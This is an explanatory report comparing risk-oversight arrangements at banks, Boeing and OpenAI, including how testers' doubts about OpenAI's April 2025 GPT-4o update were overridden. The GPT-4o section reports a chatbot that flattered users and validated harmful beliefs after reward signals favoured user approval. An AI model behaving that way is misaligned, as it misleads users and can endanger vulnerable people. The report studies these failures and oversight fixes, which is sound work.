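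Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a constant culture, but not the effect of changes such as a new chief executive who cuts risk and promotes the risk officer in the same year. To address this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that should affect a bank's losses only through its risk function. Their instrument was the average rise in index scores among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000. Higher scores predicted from this instrument were still associated with lower tail risk.

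The method works only if similar-sized banks shared nothing else that later affected their losses. That is hard to guarantee, since they often share lines of business and face similar pressure from regulators. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot explain the whole result. Aebi and colleagues had no valid instrumental variable, so their findings on reporting lines are weaker evidence of causation.

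The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test because it made some banks adopt changes they had not chosen. It required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, used the law as a natural experiment and found that these requirements did not reduce risk.

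This is the strongest causal evidence, and it suggests that appointing a chief risk officer is unlikely to achieve much by itself. It is less informative about officers with real power, because a bank forced to appoint one may give that officer very little power. Ellul and Yerramilli had also considered that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors while traders and executives kept control.

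### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets before it failed in March 2023. According to Kroll and colleagues, its risk department responded to worrying results from an interest-rate stress test by changing the model.

Banks have long known that bonds lose value when interest rates rise, so this was not an emergent risk. The bank tested for it, and the test produced a warning. But the results of such tests depend on assumptions, including how long depositors will leave their money. If analysts assume deposits will stay longer, a rise in rates looks less dangerous, even though the bank still owns the same bonds.

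Assumptions sometimes need correcting, even after an unwelcome result, but everyone involved may prefer the more reassuring number. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department weakened its own warning, whereas managers at Morton Thiokol had to overrule their engineers before Challenger could fly. A bank could guard against that preference by requiring staff to show directors the results under both the old and the new assumptions, and by having someone outside the risk department approve the change.

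The bank later went without a chief risk officer for about eight months. Insurance Journal (2023), citing the bank's proxy statement to shareholders, reported that Laura Izurieta stopped performing the role in April 2022 and left in October, and that Kim Olson took over in December. Olson worked in New York, across the country from most of the bank's other leaders, and had held the post for about three months when the bank failed.

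The gap left the bank without its most senior risk specialist while interest rates were rising quickly. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the stress test came well before Izurieta stepped back. An index built from annual filings might have missed the gap, since the bank had a chief risk officer at both the start and the end of 2022.

The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, reviewed the bank's failure within weeks. It concluded that the board and management had failed to manage their risks, and called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", as Zahn (2023) reported in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*. It also found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to get the problems they found fixed.

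Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost the fund that insures bank deposits an estimated $16.1 billion, according to a summary of the Federal Reserve inspector general's findings on the research blog beSpacific. The inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, guidance telling supervisors to assess forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. A bank's current profits can look healthy while its exposure to a future rise in interest rates grows.

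When the Federal Reserve announced its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, it acknowledged that its staff had done the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. It had hired an outside reviewer by March 2026, according to the Texas Bankers Association's *Independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure to be conducted* (2026).

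## Boeing: how an expert panel assessed safety management

Public filings show whether a bank has a chief risk officer and how much it pays that person, but not what happens when the officer objects to a plan. An assessor with a legal right to enter the company can ask about that. The US Congress ordered such an assessment of the aircraft maker Boeing after two crashes, and the expert panel reported in February 2024.

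### The 737 MAX and Boeing's certifying employees

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Funk (2026) writes in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the crashes were later blamed on a new software system Boeing had developed for the aircraft. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this system. The company argued to regulators that the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, but the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. The danger came from the combination of software, aircraft and uninformed crews, so the tanker's good record could not reveal it.

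The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, delegates much of the checking of designs and aircraft to manufacturers' employees, and Congress has encouraged it to do so, as *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains. At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees, known as unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. They have a form of stop authority because they can withhold an approval that the company needs. They must act independently of Boeing in this work, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

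### The panel's powers and method

The U.S. Congress set the panel's mandate in section 103 of an aviation reform act, which became law in December 2020 as part of *H. R. 133*. Congress wanted to know whether Boeing's safety management promoted a good safety culture, whether the company had instilled a commitment to safety in the staff who support delegated work, and whether it could make sound decisions on the FAA's behalf.

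The law gave the panel 24 members from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and other manufacturers, together with two independent experts and a lawyer. If a majority thought it necessary, the panel could enter Boeing's premises, inspect unredacted records and interview employees of Boeing and the FAA. The FAA could limit, suspend or end Boeing's delegated authority after reviewing the panel's findings.

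Some panel members had an interest in the outcome. One managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing's certification work, and two came from unions that represent Boeing employees. But a finding needed the support of 10 members and a recommendation needed 18, so no single group could adopt one on its own. The law also required the panel to attach any dissenting views, and the published report contains none.

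The FAA was supposed to convene the panel within 30 days of the law's enactment, but its first meeting took place in March 2023, more than two years late. The panel then divided into three teams:

- The documentation team analysed more than 100 procedures and policies. In all, Boeing supplied over 4,000 pages.
- The survey team analysed seven surveys that Boeing and two unions had conducted. The panel ran no survey of its own.
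- The interview team spoke to more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, for at least an hour each. Those from Boeing ranged from assembly workers to a board director, and the panel met them at six company sites or online.

The FAA published the result as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Of the recommendations, 44 are for Boeing alone, seven are for the FAA, and two are for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

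Even with these powers, the panel depended on Boeing in practical ways. It sent its requests through two contacts at the company, and its members signed nondisclosure agreements that kept them from using assistants or publishing proprietary information. Some interviewees mentioned that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also used words such as "some" and "many", without counts, to describe how common problems were. Its report is therefore good evidence that the problems existed, but it gives little idea of how many employees they affected.

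### Reporting lines and retaliation

In 2021 Boeing moved the administration of its unit members away from the design engineers and business units whose work they judge. The unit members now belong to the office of the chief aerospace safety officer, who reports to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2022 the company added an ombudsperson to advise unit members on concerns about their work.

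The panel concluded that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. For some engineers, however, it existed only "on paper". They had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures the panel reviewed still referred to the old structure, and none explained how work should proceed under the new one.

Managers could still punish a unit member through decisions on pay or through furlough rankings, which help determine who is sent home when work is short. The company supervisor who had authority over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. Some unit members told the panel that their managers' behaviour had changed or that they had received new assignments they had not asked for.

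The legal definition of interference covers "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats, as well as other duties that conflict with a unit member's delegated work. A slightly worse pay ranking is hard to fit into this definition, and the manager's reason for giving it is even harder to prove. The panel suggested that Boeing look for improvements even when an investigation does not substantiate a complaint of interference.

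Boeing's protections also made some unit members and other engineers hesitant to discuss whether a design complied with the rules. Interviewees described heated discussions that people had perceived as interference. If the two groups avoid each other, unit members learn about a design later, when changing it is more expensive. The panel recommended making clear that unit members can mentor colleagues and help them prepare evidence without undue influence.

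Independence from Boeing did not protect unit members from being overruled by the regulator. FAA employees described cases in which their managers reached agreements with Boeing that overrode both unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. At NASA, a manager who rejects a formal dissent must at least explain the decision to the dissenter.

Boeing had enough unit members at the time and had given them adequate facilities and support. But experienced people had left or retired during the pandemic, and those who remained had less time to train others. A count of staff would not have shown this loss of experience. Experience matters for emergent risks because an inexperienced engineer can follow a test procedure but may not recognise a problem that the procedure does not cover.

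### Human-factors specialists and pilots

Human-factors specialists study how people use a machine and how its design leads them into error. They are well placed to notice a risk like the one on the 737 MAX, which depended as much on what pilots knew as on the software.

According to the panel, these specialists had been central to designing the Boeing 757 and 767 flight decks and had worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area. Their influence later eroded through a series of changes rather than a single decision, as Boeing reorganised, cut staff, dispersed their expertise and moved its headquarters away. Boeing told the panel it was rebuilding this expertise, and the panel urged it to move faster.

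Pilots also lacked a dependable route to senior decision-makers. Some interviewees thought that whether pilots were heard depended on who the executives were. The panel recommended a documented process for resolving every flight-safety concern pilots raise, so that they would not have to rely on a sympathetic executive.

### Managers' and workers' accounts of safety culture

The panel observed a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's chairman told shareholders in 2023 that the company had "matured" its safety management system. Yet many employees the panel interviewed could not describe the company's safety culture efforts or their purpose, and people across all disciplines doubted that the efforts would last.

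The gap is clearest in how employees report concerns. In 2019 Boeing launched an online portal called Speak Up, which the company's policy describes as a preferred way to report a concern. Employees distrusted its anonymity, did not know which of several reporting systems to use, and preferred to tell their managers. A manager may well fix the problem, but managers did not consistently enter these concerns into the safety management system. If workers at two factories notice related oddities and tell different managers, the connection may go unnoticed.

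The managers who received concerns could also have reasons to play them down. Some investigated safety reports from within their own reporting chain while deciding the pay, promotion and discipline of the people who made them. This made some employees hesitate to report. Those who did report often never learned the outcome.

Boeing had introduced the slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen" to encourage openness. The panel saw Boeing paying attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. Executives also had only a modest financial reason to listen, since product safety accounted for about 4% of their annual incentive award for 2022.

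### What aviation rules require

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the United States both require safety management systems, though their rules differ in detail. The American rule, in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2015), has applied to large airlines for years. The FAA extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2024 and gave existing ones until 28 May 2027 to comply. Boeing's system was voluntary when the panel examined it, although in a 2015 settlement with the FAA the company had pledged to implement one.

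The rule begins with an accountable executive, who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff those operations need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety. This makes it harder for a senior leader to claim that someone else was responsible for safety or controlled the budget.

ICAO also requires a safety manager to run the system. *Safety Manager*, an article from the aviation reference site SKYbrary, says this person should raise safety issues directly with top management and ideally have no operational duties. The American rule does not require a post with that title, but the accountable executive must appoint enough managers to coordinate the system, help identify hazards and report regularly on its performance. None of these managers is required to have stop authority.

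The rule is less demanding about resources. It requires a "clear statement" that the company will provide what the system needs, which a company can write without hiring anyone. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) goes further and advises organisations to analyse their activities to find out how many people and which specialists they need.

Employees must have a confidential way to report hazards and concerns without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers covered by the rule must also send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. ICAO also recommends that only a few people know who made a report, that the reporter be told the outcome, and that investigators ideally come from outside the area concerned. Boeing fell short of the last two recommendations.

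These rules suit emergent risks in some respects. Companies must look for hazards whenever they introduce or change a system, examine its connections with other systems, and keep looking for new hazards afterwards. But the American rule defines a hazard as something that could "foreseeably" contribute to an accident, which an employee with a vague worry may struggle to show. ICAO's manual also warns that some hazards do not fit the categories companies use to sort reports. A report that fits no category may be the first sign of an emergent risk, so someone needs to read such reports individually.

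### Checking that an arrangement works

On paper, Boeing met much of this standard before the panel arrived. In 2020 the FAA accepted the safety management system of the company's commercial aircraft business as meeting the intent of the rules, and the panel agreed that its procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks. But the panel believed that these procedures focused on compliance, and that an average employee could not learn from them what to do.

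An assessor can confirm that an arrangement exists by reading a policy or an organisation chart, but to find out whether it works, they have to see how people use it and what happens afterwards.

| Arrangement | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works | What the panel found at Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reporting line | An organisation chart | Staff take direction from the new supervisor | Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors |
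| Protection from retaliation | A policy and an ombudsperson | Staff can refuse an approval without harm to their careers | Some described unwanted reassignments |
| Employee reporting | An online portal | Staff trust it and receive answers | Staff doubted its anonymity and often heard nothing |
| Safety training | A count of people who completed it | Staff can explain their own role | Boeing's measures did not cover competence |

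The panel interpreted the law's phrase "effectiveness of measures" as covering both the steps Boeing had taken and any measurements of their results, and it asked the company for evidence of both. Boeing described many steps to protect the judgement of its unit members but supplied no measurements. The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring whether those steps worked, and that the panel itself could not determine their effect.

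The panel criticised Boeing partly because it believed the company had to demonstrate its commitment to safety, much as NASA's safety advisers wanted engineers to prove that a spacecraft was safe. This is a reasonable demand of a company that certifies its own aircraft. But some of the resulting findings describe a lack of evidence, such as missing measurements, more than a known fault, and missing measurements do not prove that a reform has failed.

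An informal arrangement can also work without being written down. The panel accepted that telling a manager might solve problems effectively at Boeing, but it could not verify this because nobody recorded the concerns systematically.

ICAO warns against judging a safety management system by its performance indicators alone and recommends combining them with audits, staff surveys and checks on whether the same events recur. Most outside raters of AI companies see only published policies, so they can rarely use these other kinds of evidence.

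### Findings by regulators and investigators in 2025 and 2026

In January 2024, weeks before the expert panel reported, the cover over an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the bolts that should have held the cover in place. In June 2025 it concluded that Boeing had failed to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to consistently follow its procedure for removing parts, which was meant to ensure that someone recorded each removal and put the parts back. The board also blamed ineffective oversight by the FAA.

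Later that year the FAA proposed a $3.1 million penalty against Boeing. The company has since paid the penalty, which *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) describes as covering production and safety violations on the 737. Among other things, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The violations dated from September 2023 to February 2024, while the panel was at work. The allegation is a more specific example of pressure than any in the panel's report.

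The FAA took over the final safety approval of each new 737 MAX in 2019, and of each new 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did these approvals in alternate weeks, and the FAA compared the results to check Boeing's work. Funk writes that both sets of inspectors were reporting similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to resume approving all these aircraft. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) attributes the decision to an eight-month review of production and quality systems. The FAA has also raised its limit on 737 MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47.

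The comparison is better evidence than a revised manual because it tests the inspectors' actual decisions. But the inspectors knew that the FAA was watching, and the test covered only the last check on finished aircraft. It could not show whether anyone would listen to an engineer who doubted a new design, or how raising those doubts would affect the engineer's pay.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in September 2024 and said it was tracking the completion of each. It continues to check Boeing, which must pass an FAA audit before it delivers aircraft from a new 737 assembly line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

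The FAA now faces similar scrutiny. The US transport department's inspector general is examining how it supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German news report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. In January 2026, US senators introduced the *FAA SMS Compliance Review Act of 2026*, which would create an expert panel to review safety management at the FAA. A Senate committee has since advanced the bill, as Ryan reports in *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review*.

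## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against favourable metrics

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had sensed a problem before the update's release, but the company went ahead because other tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

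Most of the detail comes from two accounts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains the company's checks and its decision. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was.

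### The checks before launch

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on a new version of the model. The last was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Evidence to weigh | Generally good |
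| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced model designers who spent time using it | Evidence to weigh | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Could block a launch | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small A/B tests | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Evidence to weigh | Users liked it |

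Only the safety evaluations could block a launch, and they were mostly designed to catch people who wanted to misuse the model. A user who asks for reassurance about a bad decision does not intend to misuse it. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block a launch.

OpenAI added further tests and red teaming for models that might be capable of severe harm and for risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Ten days before the release, OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from the risks in its Preparedness Framework (Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025), although that is a different problem from flattering individual users.

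### How separate improvements produced the fault

Near the end of a model's training, OpenAI has it write answers to many prompts and scores them with several reward signals. These signals estimate, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe or likely to please users. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The result depends on the signals' relative weights.

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

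To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer five points above a flattering one, and three proposed changes each shift the comparison by two points in favour of flattery. The frank answer still wins by three points after any one change, so engineers who tested each change separately would see it win every time. If all three changes are combined, the frank answer loses by one point and training starts to favour flattery.

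Lambert argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to raise. Pleasing people enough to earn a thumbs-up may be easier than being right. An OpenAI model designer also attributed some of the unintended behaviour to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

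Sycophancy was a familiar risk, although the way these changes combined was emergent. A researcher had described it in 2021, and OpenAI had stated in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had developed a test for it in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report a simpler explanation from inside OpenAI, that engineers had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Somebody could have anticipated that problem without knowing how all the changes would interact.

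None of OpenAI's launch tests of the combined model measured sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet turned that work into a launch test. The company therefore had people who understood the danger, but it made little use of their knowledge in its release process.

### The warning before launch

OpenAI had some indication of a problem before the testers saw this version. In March 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few deputies and asked them to investigate. The company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

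The April update began as many slightly different versions of GPT-4o. Staff narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety, then tested those with users. Users preferred the version staff called HH and were the most likely to return each day when using it. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then ran its vibe check and felt that something was off.

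According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI does acknowledge earlier internal discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o.

Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team described HH as too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with exaggerated language.

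Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not record it as a finding of the formal test. The decision-makers may then have received a vaguer warning than the one their colleagues were discussing. If they had seen the Slack discussion, however, they knew what the testers feared and could have asked for a test of it. The published accounts do not show whether they saw the discussion.

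The testers' concern reached people with the power to act, so escalation worked at least in part. OpenAI describes an explicit choice between the expert testers' "subjective flags" and the favourable test results. The testers had no authority to stop the release, and the company launched the update because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI has not named the person who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

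### The case for and against launching

The decision to release the update was more defensible at the time than it seems now. Lambert estimates that OpenAI's process produced hundreds of signals, most of which apparently favoured the update. Models often feel odd during development, and staff who try to say what is wrong with one can convince themselves either that there is a problem or that there isn't. A company that stopped every time a tester had a vague doubt would hold back many good models.

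Some testers said they were worried about tone and style, and users were also a reasonable source of evidence on those. The testers might have just preferred the old personality. OpenAI could also reverse the update within days, which NASA could not do with the Challenger launch.

But the users' reactions were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by the same measure, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well even if it had become less helpful. The favourable result therefore could not settle the testers' doubt, however many users were in the trial. The spot check was valuable because the testers judged the model against OpenAI's principles, not by whether they enjoyed the conversation.

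Daily return rates had a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. More frequent use was therefore a doubtful sign that a model was good for people, although the study does not prove that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

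OpenAI could also have postponed the launch for a few days to investigate. Suppose there was a one-in-ten chance that the testers had sensed a serious fault, and that a short investigation would have found it. A delay would then have been worthwhile if releasing the fault would do more than ten times as much harm as waiting. The investigators could have started with the publicly available sycophancy tests that Georgetown Law lists, including one from Anthropic.

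Some people in the AI industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert rejects this and attributes the flattery to a training and evaluation error. He says that people who train model behaviour at leading companies have more immediate concerns than keeping users engaged. That may be true of the trainers, but by April 2025 the product team had made users' return rates an important measure of success, and that measure could favour a flattering model even if nobody wanted one.

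### Release and rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints began almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When another claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking their truth.

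By Sunday OpenAI knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday 28 April they began returning users to an earlier version. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said the rollback restored an earlier version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. It was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had publicly acknowledged were too flattering. OpenAI kept it because reverting further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst version but left the underlying problem in the product, and OpenAI had again given measurable gains more weight than a known behavioural fault.

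OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it used their feedback. This might reduce the appeal of empty praise, which people may tire of. It would help less when someone stays satisfied with a chatbot that keeps confirming a false belief.

### The promise to let qualitative signals block a launch

On 2 May OpenAI announced changes to its launch process. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would also explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It committed to blocking launches because of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

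A sycophancy test helps detect a fault OpenAI has already seen. The commitment on qualitative signals matters more for emergent risks, because it allows a warning to count before anyone has built a test for the problem. Under the old process, what the testers had noticed carried less weight because they could not measure it.

But OpenAI did not say how many testers must object, who decides whether their concern is serious enough, how long a halt lasts, or who can override it. The promise gives testers a stronger argument, but not the authority to call a halt. Leaders can still judge a qualitative warning too weak, and unlike NASA's dissent procedure, the promise does not require them to explain why.

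In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Outsiders still did not know who had approved the April update or what score a model needed for release.

### Evidence from later models

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating and more likely to challenge delusional thinking. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI's safety work had evidently affected the product, but these results cannot show whether a tester's doubts had ever delayed a launch.

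The commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" because the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his announcement set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff who object to a warm and popular model have to make their case to colleagues trying to meet such goals.

A stranger and less serious fault best shows how OpenAI has since handled staff observations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to use the words "goblin" and "gremlin" unusually often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that the use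 of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but did not consider this especially alarming.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and this time staff found the source. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and one called "Nerdy" produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage its playful style had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI removed the signal and retired the personality.

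By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress them. OpenAI does not mention delaying the launch. Stopping a release over harmless metaphors would have been excessive, so this case is little evidence of what the company would do if testers sensed something dangerous.

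It does show staff turning a casual observation into an investigation that found the cause. They had an advantage over the April 2025 testers because they could count how often a word appeared. A feeling that a model is slightly off gives investigators much less to search for. Finding the cause still took months after the first count, which allowed another model to learn the same habit.

None of these accounts describes OpenAI stopping a launch because of a qualitative signal alone, but this is weak evidence that it has never done so, because companies rarely announce the versions they reject. Testers may have sent a candidate model back for more training without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

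### Lawsuits and investigations

Lawsuits could eventually reveal more about the decision to launch HH, but those from 2026 have added little. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) is Tech Justice Law's complaint on behalf of the mother of a 24-year-old woman who died by suicide in July 2025. It alleges that the April update made the model more sycophantic and that later updates deepened the woman's attachment to ChatGPT. She died more than two months after the rollback, so the case concerns the design of GPT-4o much more than the few days when HH was live.

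Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI* (2026) relies heavily on press reports and public statements for its allegations about how OpenAI managed safety. These allegations concentrate on the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when Altman allegedly overruled safety staff who wanted more time for testing.

Also in June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and internal company policies, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it would cooperate. Eight states filed separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026, alleging that the company had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) reports that Arizona's case also challenges the chatbot's design. If the states obtain and publish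 the Slack discussion and the launch approval for HH, those records could show what the testers warned about and who decided to go ahead.

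## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026: promised computing power and changing reporting lines

Besides the testers who doubted the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had teams that studied more severe dangers full time. It promised in writing what resources these teams would receive and how their findings would reach its leaders. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power at the time to a team researching how to control superhuman AI, and it set up a second team to test its models for catastrophic risks. It dissolved the first team within a year. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded the second, which the company denies. That month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for safety reasons.

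### The promise of 20% of computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 in a post called *Introducing Superalignment*. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. They hoped to work out within four years how people could keep control of AI systems far more intelligent than humans. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the four years.

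The researchers needed computing power because they tested their ideas by training and running large models. Without it, a researcher who suspects that a method of control will fail on a more capable model cannot investigate.

The announcement did not say when OpenAI would use the computing power. OpenAI promised it for work on the problem rather than to the team specifically, and expected other teams to contribute, so it could have counted a good deal of other safety work towards the total. The phrase "secured to date" also meant that the promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, while its supply was growing fast.

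The possible readings of the promise imply very different amounts of computing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over the next four years, or 1,500 in all. A promise of 20 units spread over the whole period would be 1.3% of that total, and a promise of 20 units every year would be 5.3%. A promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would be 300 units, fifteen times as much as on the narrowest reading.

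In May 2024 Fortune reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

Leike had resigned earlier that month. He wrote on the social network X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups.

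Fortune's sources were anonymous and Leike gave no figures, but he had led the team and made his complaint under his own name. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise, because it still had three years to catch up, but that would have been little help to a researcher with an urgent question in early 2024. The team could not count on getting chips when it needed them, and had to request them from leaders who also had to allocate chips to products. NASA funds its technical authorities separately to avoid this kind of dependence.

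A more useful promise would have set an amount of computing power for each quarter, stated whose work counted towards it, and named someone outside the product business to hear appeals when requests were refused. OpenAI's current safety framework has none of these. It makes the chief executive, or a designee, responsible for resourcing the work "where necessary".

### From test results to a decision

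OpenAI's Preparedness team had a different job from Superalignment. OpenAI (2025) described that job as identifying, forecasting and quantifying new capabilities and the catastrophic risks they might bring. The company's original Preparedness Framework of December 2023 set up both the team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

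The current version, which OpenAI published in April 2025, gives the advisory group detailed duties but assigns none to a Preparedness team. OpenAI can therefore reorganise or abolish the team without breaking its own rules, provided that somebody still does the tests. The procedure for a new model runs as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and write a Capabilities Report, which includes any observations that should affect how readers interpret the results.
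2. The advisory group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.
3. For a model that crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could happen, how well each protection works and what risk remains.
4. The advisory group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
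5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board's Safety and Security Committee can review. The board can reverse it or order a different course.

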